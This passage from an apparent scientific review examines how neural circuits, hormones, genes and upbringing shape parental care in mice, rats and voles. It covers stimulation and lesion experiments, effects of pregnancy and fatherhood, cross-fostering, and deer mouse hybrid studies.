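In Wu and colleagues' experiment, virgin males groomed pups while the light was on and nearly always attacked them when it was off. The light more likely activated an existing connection than taught the males to groom, since we would expect a learned habit to persist at least partly in the unlit trials. Kohl and colleagues located part of that connection in the fibres from the MPOA to the periaqueductal grey.

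Grooming is a modest test, however, because mice lick themselves every day and could apply a well-practised movement to a pup. Other experiments provide stronger evidence by producing fuller care. Miyamichi describes virgin males that stopped killing pups and began to care for them after researchers activated their oxytocin neurons with chemogenetics. The treatment raised activity in the calcitonin-receptor neurons of the MPOA, which promote care, and lowered it in the urocortin-3 neurons, which promote attacks. Li and colleagues also found that activating Esr1 neurons in the MPOA reduced attacks on pups and increased paternal behaviour in males.

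This is good evidence that a male mouse has a usable pathway for care before he has ever cared for pups. But these males, like the males without vomeronasal signals, had grown up with a mother, and the experiments do not show that they would have found pups rewarding without the artificial signal.

The effect of stimulation also depends on the rest of the brain. In *Novel aspect of oxytocin neurons mediating parental behavior and aversive burying behavior*, Xiong, Tsuchida and colleagues (2024) used light to stimulate oxytocin neurons in virgin males, some of which had lost about half of their neurons that make melanin-concentrating hormone. Males with all of these neurons were more likely to crouch over the pups. About half of the males with the partial loss buried the pups in bedding, which the team interpreted as avoidance. Both groups received the same stimulation, so activating oxytocin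 neurons is not enough by itself to produce care.

Stimulation sometimes changes how quickly an animal responds without reversing the response. *PVN-mPFC OT projections modulate pup-directed pup care or attacking* describes experiments that used light to stimulate oxytocin fibres in the front of the cortex in mandarin voles, which form pairs. Males that already cared for pups approached and retrieved them sooner, while caring females did not change. Voles that attacked pups took longer to do so.

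### Shared cells, and states versus actions

Light makes many neurons fire together in a rhythm the experimenter chose. Natural activity is more selective, so an artificial pattern may produce fragments of behaviour, as it did when fathers groomed more and crouched less. Stimulation may also activate cells with unrelated functions. Jamieson and Kohl note that Esr1 neurons in the MPOA contribute to mating and to torpor, a state in which body temperature and activity fall sharply. A torpid mouse would be unlikely to attack a pup, so a drop in attacks would by itself be weak evidence of a caring motive. Retrieval is much harder to explain by torpor. The Esr1 neurons of the BNST are no more specialised, since silencing them in males reduces both mating and fights with other males.

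Given this overlap, the neurons might encode particular actions, such as licking or carrying, or something more general. Jamieson and Kohl suggest that galanin neurons may mainly represent an emotional or motivational state that makes several suitable actions more likely, while other circuits and the situation determine which one the animal performs. On this view, stimulation puts the animal in a caring state, and what it then does depends on the pup in front of it.

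The recordings by Kohl and colleagues give some support to each account. Galanin neurons as a whole were active when mice sniffed, groomed and retrieved pups. These are different movements, but all are directed at pups, and similar mouth movements directed at other things did not activate the neurons. The neurons were also inactive during crouching and nest building, so they do not simply signal that the animal is in a caring mood. Those that project to the periaqueductal grey were active specifically during grooming, which looks more like a code for one action. A general state in the MPOA could still feed into specialised outputs, so both accounts may be partly right.

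One way to separate them is to switch the neurons on when there is no pup. A neuron that directly triggers licking should make the mouse lick even without one, while a neuron that maintains a state might make it search, or cause no visible change until a pup appeared. Wu and colleagues' pup trials could not test this, because the light came on only when a male was already touching a pup.

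## Following animals through youth, pregnancy and fatherhood

Experiments that switch cells on show what a circuit can do on the day of the test, but the circuit changes greatly over months. As a mouse grows up, becomes pregnant or fathers a litter, the circuit's neurons gain and lose connections and fire more or less readily, and the mouse's treatment of pups changes too. Some of these changes happen in animals that have had nothing to learn from, even though they look like learning.

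### Care that starts overnight

Young mice abruptly start caring for pups between their 14th and 15th days of life, about a week before weaning. *Overnight circuit remodelling drives juvenile alloparental care* (2025), by Jamieson and colleagues, traces this change to the galanin neurons of the MPOA. These neurons start responding to pups at the same age, and when the team silenced them with chemogenetics, the young mice stopped caring for pups. Jamieson (2024) had already reported, in *Preoptic circuit remodelling underlies alloparental care in juvenile mice*, that juveniles give about as much care as adult virgin females.

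At this age, the fibres leaving the galanin neurons looked much like an adult's, but the neurons received inputs from far more cells than adult ones do. The team traced these inputs using viruses that pass from one neuron to the next. Much of the surplus disappeared between days 14 and 15 because of microglia, the brain's immune cells. When the team destroyed the microglia, the inputs stayed as they were and the mice did not start caring for pups.

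Although the galanin neurons had fewer inputs after the change, spontaneous signals reached them more often in Jamieson's recordings, so the remaining connections may be more active.

Learning is a poor explanation for this. Practice usually produces gradual improvement, whereas these mice changed within about a day, whatever their earlier social experience. The microglia result also identifies a physical process that has to happen first. That evidence is limited because microglia do other work in the brain, and losing them might make a young mouse generally unwell. But both the inputs and the behaviour failed to mature, which makes a specific effect on the inputs more likely.

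Young mice evidently do not need previous experience of caring for others. The experiment does not rule out every effect of the environment, though, since these mice also had a mother, and Jamieson and Kohl note that signals from the vomeronasal organ help shape the developing preoptic area.

Juvenile males and females both care for pups, and only later do many males become hostile to them. Jamieson and Kohl infer that puberty reshapes the circuit differently in each sex. Removing the testes or ovaries before puberty makes both sexes worse at caring for pups in adulthood. Treating males with oestradiol or a form of testosterone makes them more likely to attack pups later. It also alters signalling in the rhomboid nucleus of the BNST, where lesions reduce pup killing.

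After puberty, male hormones continue to affect how mice treat pups. *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting* describes an experiment that deleted the receptor for testosterone and similar hormones from the MPOA galanin neurons of eight adult virgin males. None of them attacked pups, and they groomed pups for longer than eight control males did, though they did not crouch or build nests more. Fewer virgin females retrieved pups when given a permanently active version of the receptor. So an adult virgin male's hostility to pups depends partly on a hormone acting on these neurons at the time. Young males openly use the capacity for care that is hidden in adult virgin males and appears when they lose their vomeronasal signals.

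### What pregnancy does to galanin neurons

*Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy* (Ammari, Monaca and colleagues, 2023) compared virgin female mice with females of the same strain on day 18 of pregnancy, shortly before giving birth. The virgins took an average of 478 seconds to retrieve a pup, while the pregnant females took 40 seconds, and all of them retrieved. The pregnant females also crouched over pups more and spent most of the test in the nest.

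The first ten females had met pups repeatedly during the experiment, so they might simply have improved with practice. Three comparisons argue against this:

- Nine females that met pups only twice, once as virgins and once on day 18, improved in the same ways.
- Ten females without ovaries met pups repeatedly over a similar period and did not improve.
- Females that met pups for the first time on day 18 were also more parental than virgins.

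Sensitisation can produce care in females without ovaries, but it usually takes much longer contact with pups than these tests allowed.

The ovaries release oestradiol and progesterone, whose levels rise steeply in pregnancy. Both hormones act through receptors inside cells that change which genes are active. To find out where this matters, Ammari and colleagues used a virus to delete one receptor or the other, first from cells throughout the MPOA and then only from its galanin neurons, which make up about a fifth of the cells in the region. The groups were small, with five to 13 mice in each. Deleting either receptor did not change the behaviour of virgins, but it completely prevented the increase in retrieval, crouching and time in the nest during pregnancy. The mice still approached pups as quickly as controls did.

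The mice still cared poorly for their pups after giving birth. Neither the hormones released at birth nor the first days with a litter made up for what they had missed during pregnancy.

In slices of brain tissue, the team could measure what each hormone did to individual galanin neurons. The two had almost entirely separate effects.

| | Oestradiol | Progesterone |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the neurons | Less firing at rest, but a stronger response to stimulation | More dendritic spines (the small outgrowths that receive signals) and more excitatory inputs |
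| Effect of deleting its receptor | Firing stays as in a virgin, but the new inputs still form | No new inputs form, but firing still changes |
| How long the change lasts | Response to stimulation reverts soon after birth; resting activity recovers within about a month | Still present about a month after birth |

A hormone can both quieten a neuron and make it more excitable, probably because the two effects involve different channels in the cell's membrane. One channel lets potassium leak out, which keeps the neuron below its firing threshold. The other resets the neuron quickly after each pulse, so that it can keep firing under strong input that would make a virgin's neuron stop. A pregnant female's galanin neurons are therefore quiet at rest but respond vigorously to input.

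Recordings in living mice showed that fewer galanin neurons were active overall in late pregnancy, and fewer took part when the female retrieved or groomed a pup. Those that responded to a pup did so sooner, and their activity distinguished pups more clearly from other animals and objects. Ammari and colleagues suggest that lower background activity makes the signal about pups easier to use. The clearer distinction lasted at least a month after birth, as did most of the changes in behaviour. Familiarity may explain part of the clearer distinction, because the females met pups at each recording session.

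Deleting either receptor abolished the entire gain in care, even though it spared the cellular changes caused by the other hormone, so the female needs both sets of changes. Timing also matters. Jamieson and Kohl describe experiments on rats without ovaries in which four to ten days of progesterone made a later, smaller dose of oestradiol effective. In mice, care appears within hours when oestradiol follows the withdrawal of progesterone, but prolonged oestradiol makes retrieval and nest building worse.

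Oestradiol cannot teach a female what a pup smells like or where to carry one, because it is the same molecule whether or not she will soon meet pups. When a female in late pregnancy retrieves the first pup she has met as an adult, her brain must already contain most of what she needs, and the hormones make it easier to use. The pregnancy experiments are therefore good evidence of a circuit that changes on a schedule without instruction.

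Rats do not need to go through vaginal birth to become maternal either. Mothers that deliver by Caesarean section still show substantial maternal behaviour, according to Jamieson and Kohl, although later work found that they retrieve pups more slowly and groom them less. Oxytocin, which the brain normally releases during birth, partly corrects this.

Pregnancy and nursing also change cells outside the galanin population. *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling* describes a small group of excitatory neurons at the front of the preoptic area that respond to the arrival of pups in mothers, but not in fathers or virgins of either sex. Of the 81 genes whose activity differed between these animals, 75 had changed specifically in mothers. One was the gene for the oxytocin receptor, which was almost undetectable in virgin females. Prolactin, a hormone that is high in nursing mothers, seems to switch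 this gene on.

Artificially activating these neurons made virgin females retrieve pups sooner and crouch over them for longer. But silencing the same neurons in mothers had no notable effect, and deleting either the oxytocin or the prolactin receptor from excitatory cells there only delayed retrieval. Mothers appear to have several overlapping ways to strengthen care, as one might expect, since every litter needs care to survive.

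### A change in excitability in fathers

Males go through none of this, yet a male mouse that attacked pups may gather them into a nest within weeks of mating. Li and colleagues (2026) traced part of this change to Trpc5, a channel protein that lets positively charged ions into a neuron, making it more likely to fire. Fathers had more Trpc5 in their MPOA Esr1 neurons than hostile virgin males did, and these neurons fired more at rest and responded more strongly to stimulation.

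To test whether fathers need Trpc5, the team deleted it from Esr1 neurons before pairing males with females. The share of these neurons containing the protein fell from nearly 90 per cent to 30 per cent. The males mated normally, but about 53 per cent of them had deficits in retrieving pups after becoming fathers, and as a group they also groomed pups and crouched over them less. A drug that blocks the channel had similar effects in six ordinary fathers. Fathers' care therefore still depended on a working channel, rather than on a permanent change that fatherhood had made to their brains.

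The team next used a virus to add extra Trpc5 to the Esr1 neurons of virgin males. These males retrieved pups, crouched over them and built nests, although they had never lived with a pregnant female or fathered a litter. In a smaller group prepared for brain recordings, only four of seven males with extra Trpc5 retrieved pups, while four of nine controls attacked them.

Like the loss of vomeronasal signals, the extra Trpc5 channel protein led some males to care for pups without first living with a female. Fatherhood may therefore work by making certain cells easier to activate. It is still unclear what raises Trpc5 in ordinary fathers.

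Males with extra Trpc5 also froze less at the smell of a predator, escaped more readily from an enclosure and fought other males less. When placed in water, they repeatedly dived to the bottom without training. Li and colleagues suggest that exploring and escaping help a father protect his young. The treatment may simply have made the mice bolder in general. Boldness might explain why a male approaches a pup, but it is unlikely to explain why he builds a nest.

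Greater activity in the neurons is also not the whole explanation. Activating the Esr1 neurons chemogenetically reduced attacks on pups but did not produce retrieval, and a bacterial channel that keeps them active for long periods increased retrieval only modestly. Trpc5 may change how the cells respond to pups in particular, or alter their connections as well as their firing.

Mothers and fathers may arrive at similar behaviour by different routes. Pregnancy lowers the resting activity of galanin neurons, while fatherhood raises that of Esr1 neurons, and the two groups overlap. The evidence on fathers is unsettled, however. *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling* reports little difference in gene activity between fathers and virgin males in the MPOA cells that carry both the galanin and calcitonin-receptor markers. It attributes this to a change further upstream, perhaps in the vomeronasal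 organ, which responds strongly to pups in virgin males but not in fathers. The rise in Esr1 neuron activity and the small difference in gene activity could both be real if Trpc5 acts mainly in other Esr1 neurons.

### Prolactin: necessary but not the switch

Male mice need prolactin to care for pups, but a rise in prolactin does not trigger that care. Stagkourakis, Smiley and colleagues (2020), in *A Neuro-hormonal Circuit for Paternal Behavior Controlled by a Hypothalamic Network Oscillation*, compared laboratory mice, whose fathers care for pups, with laboratory rats, whose fathers avoid them. Male mice had more than four times as much prolactin in their blood as male rats, but within each species, virgins and fathers had the same level.

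The difference between the species begins with a group of dopamine neurons in the hypothalamus that suppress the release of prolactin. In male rats these neurons fire together in a slow rhythm, about once every six seconds, which keeps dopamine high. In male mice they fire out of step and more than twice as fast, and dopamine soon falls. When researchers used light to impose the slow rhythm on these neurons in mouse fathers, the fathers' prolactin fell to about a third of the level in controls, and they retrieved fewer pups. Raising prolactin above the usual level did not make fathers more caring.

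Prolactin excited 11 of 13 galanin neurons in brain slices from virgin males. The team deleted the prolactin receptor from the MPOA of six males before they became fathers. As fathers, these males were worse than six controls at nearly every part of care except nest building. Males' prolactin was presumably already high enough when they were virgins, but they were not yet using the capacity for care that it supports.

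Prolactin injections made rat fathers spend more time near pups, grooming them and crouching over them, but did not clearly increase retrieval. The same injections had no effect in seven virgin male rats, so sexual experience or fatherhood must contribute something that the hormone cannot. The result is limited evidence about why mouse fathers and rat fathers differ, because the injections raised prolactin in male rats to the level of a nursing mother, more than 50 times that of a mouse father. Giving rats a mouse-like level of prolactin for weeks would be a closer comparison.

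### Could life with a female count as learning?

Expectant males become less likely to attack pups even before they have met their own. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* describes attack-promoting neurons in the amygdalohippocampal area, another region with fibres to the MPOA. Artificially activating these neurons disrupts the decline in attacks, and in fathers it makes attacks more common. Oxytocin neurons can suppress these cells by exciting nearby inhibitory neurons, which may be one way an expectant father's brain reduces hostility.

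Li and colleagues point to changes in the strength of synapses, the junctions between neurons, as another mechanism, with examples in oxytocin neurons and a neighbouring part of the hypothalamus. Of all the changes in fathers, these are the strongest candidates for learning. Neuroscientists generally think that brains store memories by strengthening and weakening synapses, and these changes are triggered by the experience of living with a mate, rather than by age or a hormone that rises regardless of experience. On a broad definition, any lasting change of this kind would count as learning.

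The change meets this report's narrower definition only if it reflects the content of the experience, and so far there is little sign that it does. A male that has lived with a pregnant female knows something about her, but the change is in how he treats pups, which he has not yet met. The change also doesn't seem to be a memory of his own litter, since the fathers in Li and colleagues' tests retrieved unfamiliar pups. He may instead have inherited a rule that mating and living with a female turn off attacks on pups.

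Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by comparing males that live with their own pregnant mate, males that live with a pregnant stranger they had not mated with, and males that live with a female that never becomes pregnant. If every group changed in the same way, living with a female would be enough to trigger the change. If only males whose own mate was pregnant changed, they would be using information about their situation, although an inherited rule could use that information too. The strongest evidence of learning would be a change that matched the details of a male's own experience, such as greater tolerance of pups that smelled like his mate.

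### Hunger, stress and rivals

Some changes in care happen within a day or two and reverse just as quickly. The attacks by hungry virgin females, described earlier, are an example. Cao and colleagues (2025), whose experiments Jamieson and Kohl review, traced these attacks to feeding neurons that release two inhibitory chemicals, GABA and neuropeptide Y, onto the MPOA. The female's hormones determine how excitable the MPOA neurons are, and so how easily neuropeptide Y can shut them down. The same level of hunger can therefore lead her to treat a pup differently on different days of her oestrous cycle.

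Feeding and caring compete, and either can take priority. The presence of pups can also suppress eating in a hungry mouse, and so can activating excitatory MPOA neurons.

Familiarity with pups has a protective effect in stressed virgin rats, as it does in hungry virgins. Injecting a stress-related hormone into the brains of virgin females reduced retrieval and grooming, and higher doses led them to kill pups. The hormone had a weaker and shorter effect in females with previous experience of pups, and none of them killed pups. These results are the best evidence in this area that experience makes a separate contribution to care. As with sensitisation, they don't show whether the female has learned something about pups or only lost a fear of them.

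Group living raises the protein Agouti in the MPOA of male mice and makes them less caring. Raising Agouti artificially was enough to produce the same change. It is therefore more plausible that the circuit is already prepared to respond to crowding, as it is to hunger, than that males learn from living with rivals that care puts them at a disadvantage. Food and mates may be harder to get in a crowded place, so putting less effort into pups there could have been the better strategy for males over evolutionary time.

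### Plastic circuits and inherited care

Jamieson and Kohl conclude that parental circuits are "highly plastic and context dependent", and reject the older view that fixed systems control instinctive actions. They are right about the plasticity. Galanin neurons differ in their inputs, resting activity or both between 14-day-old mice, virgins and pregnant females. An account of parental care must include these differences to explain why the same animal cares for pups at one stage of life and ignores them at another.

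According to the same review, these circuits can also produce care "with little or no prior experience". The two claims are compatible because a genome can specify both a circuit and the conditions under which it changes. The mouse doesn't have to learn anything about pups for microglia to remodel the circuit's inputs at two weeks, for progesterone to add new inputs in pregnancy, or for hunger to temporarily suppress its output.

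Animals differ in how much experience they need before they care for pups. The case that little is enough is strongest for juveniles at 15 days and for mice in late pregnancy that have not met pups before, since both care for pups promptly at the first test. The case is weaker for adult males, which ordinarily need to live with a mate first, although a virus can replace that experience. It is weaker still for virgin rats, most of which need days with pups.

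Laboratory breeding may also have made care look more spontaneous than it is in nature. Stagkourakis and colleagues point out that breeders have selected laboratory mice over many generations for success in raising young, which could have favoured better parents. Most wild virgin female mice kill pups. Ammari and colleagues suggest that the hormonal changes they found might prepare wild female mice, and females of species such as rats and sheep, to care for their young at birth. If so, wild mice would depend on pregnancy far more than laboratory mice do, but would still be able to care for pups without being taught.

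## Fostering and breeding experiments: separating inheritance from upbringing

Nearly every mouse and rat described so far grew up with a mother that licked, warmed and fed it, and its later care of pups may depend on that treatment. Comparing mothers with their daughters cannot show whether it does, because a daughter normally gets her genes and her upbringing from the same animal, but cross-fostering can separate the two.

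### How a swap separates birth from rearing

Suppose that mothers of strain A lick their pups for 12 minutes an hour and mothers of strain B for 6. Researchers swap some pups between the strains at birth, wait until the female pups grow up and have litters of their own, and time their licking. The table gives invented licking times, in minutes per hour, for three possible outcomes.

| Daughter | Only birth matters | Only rearing matters | Both matter equally |
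|---|---|---|---|
| Born to A, raised by A | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Born to A, raised by B | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| Born to B, raised by A | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Born to B, raised by B | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Without the swap, researchers would see only the first and last rows, which are identical in all three cases. With it, they can measure the effect of birth by subtracting the average for the two groups born to B from the average for the two groups born to A. The same subtraction, with the daughters grouped by the mother that raised them, gives the effect of rearing. In the last column, each effect is three minutes. In real experiments, rearing may change the daughters of one strain but not the other, and then no single number describes its effect.

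Birth and rearing effects can each have several causes. A pup fostered on its first day has already spent about three weeks in its biological mother's womb, so a birth effect mixes genes with conditions before birth. A foster mother passes on her milk and microbes as well as licking the pup, and *Intergenerational transmission of maternal behavioral traits in mice* examines gut microbes as one possible route from mother to daughter. Fostering itself can also affect behaviour. Cox, So and Rissman (2013), in *Foster Dams Rear Fighters*, found that moving male mice to another mother of their own strain could change their aggression as adults, and that the effect depended on the strain. Careful experiments therefore also swap some pups between mothers of the same kind.

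### Two species of deer mice

The deer mouse and the oldfield mouse are closely related North American species with very different family lives. Oldfield mice form lasting pairs, and both parents look after the young. Deer mice mate with several partners, and the fathers provide little care. The two species can interbreed in the laboratory, unlike vole species with similarly contrasting habits.

In *The genetic basis of parental care evolution in monogamous mice*, Bendesky, Kwon and colleagues (2017) gave each parent some cotton and, half an hour later, one of its own pups. They scored the nest, timed how long the parent licked the pup and huddled over it, and recorded whether it retrieved the pup. Oldfield fathers built nests, licked and huddled as much as oldfield mothers, but retrieved pups less often. Deer mouse fathers huddled and retrieved less than deer mouse mothers, and gave less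 care overall than oldfield fathers.

The team then swapped pups between the species within a day of birth and tested them once they had become parents, with 12 to 22 animals in each group. They compared fostered and ordinary animals on four behaviours in both sexes of both species, making 16 comparisons. In 14 of them, upbringing made no detectable difference. In the other two, deer mouse males raised by oldfield parents licked and retrieved their pups less than males raised by their own species, the opposite of what we would expect if sons learned to be attentive from attentive fathers.

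This is strong evidence against the idea that a deer mouse father neglects his pups because his own father neglected him. It is weaker evidence about the influence of mothers, because mothers of the two species gave similar amounts of care when Bendesky and colleagues filmed families in their home cages for three days. A fostered pup may therefore have received much the same mothering as it would have at home. A modest effect could also go undetected in groups of this size.

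The difference in parental care between the species comes mostly from the adults rather than from oldfield pups demanding more attention. When the team gave parents pups of the other species, the parents generally treated them like their own.

Some differences between populations of wild mice disappear when the animals grow up in the same place. The review *Behavioral genetics and genomics* describes island and mainland deer mice that differ greatly in aggression in the wild, but whose offspring showed no inherited difference when reared in a common laboratory. The difference in parental behaviour between deer mice and oldfield mice persisted in a comparable test.

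### Breeding hybrids to find the genes

Fostering could not rule out an effect of the womb, but breeding hybrids largely can. Bendesky and colleagues mated deer mouse females with oldfield males, then bred the hybrid offspring with one another to produce 769 second-generation hybrids, 419 of them male. Each had a different mix of the two species' DNA, but all had hybrid parents, so none had developed in an oldfield womb or nest.

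At any point in the genome, one of these hybrids could have two oldfield copies, two deer mouse copies or one of each. The team found 12 regions where the number of oldfield copies correlated with how the animal treated its own pups. Eight of them had different effects in males and females. Similar care can therefore depend on partly different genes in fathers and mothers of the same species, much as it seems to depend on different hormones and changes in their neurons.

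Some genomic regions affected several kinds of care. One on chromosome 12 influenced huddling, licking and retrieval by fathers. Others affected a single act, including two linked only to nest building. The hybrids' behaviour followed the same pattern. Fathers that huddled more also licked more (a correlation of 0.88), but nest building was less strongly correlated with fathers' other care (0.23 to 0.43). Evolution can apparently change nest building without changing other kinds of care. The team designed the experiment to detect regions that explained at least 4 per cent of the variation within one sex, so it may have missed many smaller influences.

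The region with the largest effect, on chromosome 4, influenced nest building and contained 498 genes. One of these was the gene for vasopressin, a signalling molecule also involved in the pair bonds of voles. The gene was 2.8 times as active in the hypothalamus of deer mice, which build poorer nests, as in that of oldfield mice. First-generation hybrids have one copy from each species in every cell, and the two copies were still unequally active. Both copies shared the same cell, hormones and upbringing, so the difference must come at least partly from DNA near the gene.

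To test whether vasopressin affects nest building, the team injected it into the fluid-filled spaces of the brain in 13 oldfield mothers and 14 oldfield fathers. The parents built worse nests but licked, huddled over and retrieved their pups as before. Oxytocin, a very similar molecule, had no measurable effect. Every animal received a salt solution on the first day, vasopressin on the second and oxytocin on the third. A gradual loss of interest in building would not explain the result, because the nests had recovered by the third day. In ordinary laboratory mice, silencing vasopressin neurons in one part of the hypothalamus increased nest building, and exciting them reduced it.

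So vasopressin can suppress nest building, and the deer mouse makes more vasopressin. Another gene in the region may still account for some of the difference. Jamieson and Kohl report that giving vasopressin to the brains of rats increases caregiving, so it does not suppress care in general.

### More galanin cells and a new gland cell

The two species also differ in the cells that earlier experiments destroyed and stimulated. eLife's *The parenting styles of deer mice* (2025) summarises work by Chen and colleagues, who measured gene activity in individual cell nuclei from the preoptic area, the wider region that includes the MPOA. Four cell types were more common in one species than in the other, and oldfield mice had more cells that make galanin. Oldfield mice also had fewer genes whose activity differed between the sexes, as one might expect in a species whose fathers behave much like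 mothers. More galanin neurons could plausibly increase care, but a cell count can't show whether the extra neurons are why oldfield fathers care for pups.

Part of the inherited difference lies outside the brain. The adrenal glands, which sit near the kidneys and release hormones, are about six times heavier in oldfield mice than in deer mice after allowing for body size. Researchers at Columbia found a layer of cells in the oldfield glands that no one had seen in any other animal (Zuckerman Institute, *Some Mice May Owe Their Monogamy to a Newly Evolved Type of Cell*, 2024). These cells make a little-studied hormone called 20α-OHP, and the team estimates that the cells evolved within the past 20,000 years.

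When the researchers gave deer mice the hormone 20α-OHP, 17 per cent of them groomed their pups and carried them back to the nest, and none did so without it. Like the hormones of pregnancy, 20α-OHP must have triggered abilities these mice already had. Evolution seems to have made oldfield mice better parents partly by making them readier to use abilities that deer mice also have. But the other 83 per cent of the deer mice did not respond, so the hormone can be only part of the explanation.

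### Licking in rats follows the foster mother

Rats of a single strain gave nearly the opposite result. Some mothers in a Montreal colony licked their pups far more than others in the first week after birth, and their daughters later licked their own pups almost twice as much as the daughters of low-licking mothers did. In 1999 Darlene Francis, Michael Meaney and their colleagues swapped pups between high-licking and low-licking mothers. The daughters' licking resembled that of the mother that raised them. According to *Environmental influences on the female epigenome and behavior*, a female born to a high-licking mother but raised by a low-licking one licked her own pups little. The results resembled the column of the invented table in which only rearing matters.

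"High" and "low" mothers are the two ends of a continuous range. Observers record what each mother is doing 125 times a day for six days. Mothers whose licking is more than one standard deviation above the average count as high, and those more than one standard deviation below it count as low. If licking follows a bell curve, each group is about one-sixth of the colony. The experiments usually leave out the remaining two-thirds, so they exaggerate how much mothers in an ordinary colony differ.

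*Evidence for non-genomic transmission of ecological information via maternal behavior* describes an experiment that exposed some rat mothers to a predator. Daughters raised by exposed mothers later gave their own pups more care than daughters raised by unexposed mothers did, even if they had been born to unexposed mothers. Daughters born to exposed mothers but raised by unexposed ones showed no significant increase. The mothers did not differ beforehand, and the experimenters chose which ones met the predator, so the result is hard to explain by genes that run in more attentive families.

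### From being licked to licking

Meaney (2001) suggested that the effect of upbringing on licking was related to the gene for the oxytocin receptor. Champagne, Weaver and colleagues (2006), in *Maternal Care Associated with Methylation of the Estrogen Receptor-α1b Promoter*, looked for an earlier step. They proposed a chain of events in the MPOA that runs roughly as follows:

1. A pup that receives a lot of licking has more of a protein called Stat5b, which binds to DNA and helps to switch on the gene for oestrogen receptor alpha.
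2. A pup that receives little licking ends up with more methyl groups on the stretch of DNA that controls this gene. These small chemical tags tend to keep a gene quiet, and some of them sit where Stat5b would bind.
3. The pup that was licked less therefore grows up with fewer oestrogen receptors in her MPOA.
4. When she becomes a mother, oestrogen does less to raise the number of oxytocin receptors there, and she licks her pups less.

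The best evidence for this chain concerns the oestrogen receptor. Champagne and colleagues observed 100 mothers, chose 15 high lickers and 15 low lickers, and let them breed again. Within 12 hours of birth they moved four pups from each fostered litter to another mother. Daughters born to low lickers but raised by high lickers grew up to have as much receptor gene activity as ordinary daughters of high lickers, and the reverse swap lowered it. In pups that stayed with their own mothers, the difference was already present on the sixth day of life, before they could have had any experience as a parent. In the predator experiment, too, daughters that had received more care had more receptor activity.

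Experimental evidence also supports the last step. Blocking oxytocin receptors in the brain reduced licking by high-licking mothers to the level of low-licking mothers, without changing how long they spent with their pups. The pregnancy experiments showed that the oestrogen receptor also matters for care in mice.

The evidence on methylation is the weakest part of this explanation. Champagne and colleagues measured methylation in only five daughters per group, and they compared the unfostered offspring of high and low lickers, so inherited differences could have contributed. They also used tissue from the whole MPOA, so their measurements average over dozens of cell types and cannot show whether methylation changed in the neurons that control licking. *Broad Epigenetic Signature of Maternal Care in the Brain of Adult Rats* (2011) surveys epigenetic changes more widely, in another brain region.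 It starts from the observation that maternal care alters the activity of hundreds of genes, which a change at one gene is unlikely to explain. The oestrogen receptor is probably one of several routes by which upbringing affects care.

The first week matters a great deal, but a female's level of care can still change afterwards. Daughters of low-licking mothers lick their pups more if they live in a richer social environment after weaning, according to *Environmental influences*. Conversely, Francis-Oliveira (2026) used mice to study how mild social isolation in adolescence can impair later mothering.

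### Growing up without a mother

Fostering replaces one mother with another, but Alison Fleming's group reared female rats with no mother for most of infancy. For *Intergenerational effects of complete maternal deprivation and replacement stimulation on maternal behavior* (2001), they took pups away at three or four days old and reared them artificially until day 20. Some of these pups received minimal stroking designed to feel like licking, others received much more, and a third group stayed with their mothers. All the females later mated and had litters, and the team watched how they treated their own pups.

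In artificial rearing, researchers usually keep each pup in a cup and feed it milk with a pump. *Physiological changes of growth hormone during lactation in pup rats artificially reared* describes one version, in which experimenters drew a paintbrush along the pup's back for 45 seconds, five times a day, and added wood chips from a nest so the pup could smell other rats. A pup reared this way loses its siblings and nest as well as its mother, so researchers cannot attribute every later deficit to missing maternal care.

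The motherless females did care for their pups, but they retrieved fewer of them and spent less time licking them and crouching over them. *Epigenetic mechanisms and the transgenerational effects of maternal care* (Champagne, 2008) also describes this pattern. Extra stroking with a paintbrush in infancy partly reduced these deficits. Touch is therefore one of the things a pup needs from its mother to become an attentive mother itself.

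Shorter absences have a milder effect. Lovic, Gonzalez and Fleming (2001) repeatedly separated pups from their mothers. The separations hardly affected how the females treated pups as juveniles, but when they became mothers, they licked and crouched over their pups less.

Upbringing seems to matter even more for telling one animal from another. In *Complete maternal deprivation affects social, but not spatial, learning in adult rats*, motherless females that had received stroking did as well as others on spatial tasks but worse on three tests of social learning. They treated a juvenile they had met before like a new one. Recognising individuals is separate from the motive to care, but an animal that cannot do it will struggle to care about any one of them.

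A lack of mothering can also disrupt responses that look like reflexes. Mouse pups normally become drowsy and less stressed when someone strokes their backs. *Early-life maternal care is required for the typical development of calming responses* reports that pups reared artificially for their first two weeks did not. The researchers had to use a hardy strain because artificially reared pups of the first strains they tried consistently died within a week.

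The animals in the lesion and stimulation studies had all had mothers, so they might have learned caring behaviour from being mothered. These experiments partly answer that objection, because they show that female rats can retrieve, lick and crouch over pups after missing almost all normal mothering. But these rats had their mothers for the first few days, and they had been through pregnancy. We therefore can't infer from them whether a virgin male mouse that had never known a mother would gather pups into a nest when his vomeronasal organ was removed.

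### Why the mice and the rats gave different answers

Care can have more than one source, so the deer mouse and rat results don't contradict each other. They answer different questions: Bendesky and colleagues compared two species, while the Montreal group compared members of one. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that oldfield mouse genes set a typical level of licking at ten minutes an hour and deer mouse genes set it at four, and that a generous or sparse upbringing can shift either level by one minute. Fostering pups between the species would show a large effect of inheritance and might miss the effect of upbringing. A comparison within either species could find that upbringing explained nearly all the variation.

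Rearing does matter within some species whose fathers care for young. California mice, which belong to the same genus as deer mice, tend as adults to give about as much care as they received (Yohn, Leithead and colleagues, 2018, *Paternal Care Impacts Oxytocin Expression in California Mouse Offspring and Basal Testosterone*). In an experiment with prairie voles, ten breeding pairs each raised some of their own pups and some from another pair. The young voles' care of unfamiliar pups resembled that of the parents that had raised them (*Intergenerational transmission of alloparental behavior and oxytocin and vasopressin receptor distribution*).

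Genes, as well as upbringing, contribute to differences in maternal care within a species. Inbred strains of laboratory mice belong to one species but differ in maternal care, as *Hypothalamic expression of Peg3 gene is associated with maternal care differences* shows for two of them. A single mutation can also have an effect. Umemura, Imai and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired Maternal Behavior in Usp46 Mutant Mice*, studied a strain with a mutation in the gene *Usp46*, whose females are poor mothers. Normal females raised by mutant mothers nursed and licked pups less than other normal females, and mutant females raised by normal mothers improved. The mutation impaired the mutant mothers' care, and that poor care then passed part of the problem to the normal females they raised. Fleming, Kraemer and colleagues, in *Mothering begets mothering*, describe this kind of inheritance as only "somewhat"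 independent of genes, which seems right.

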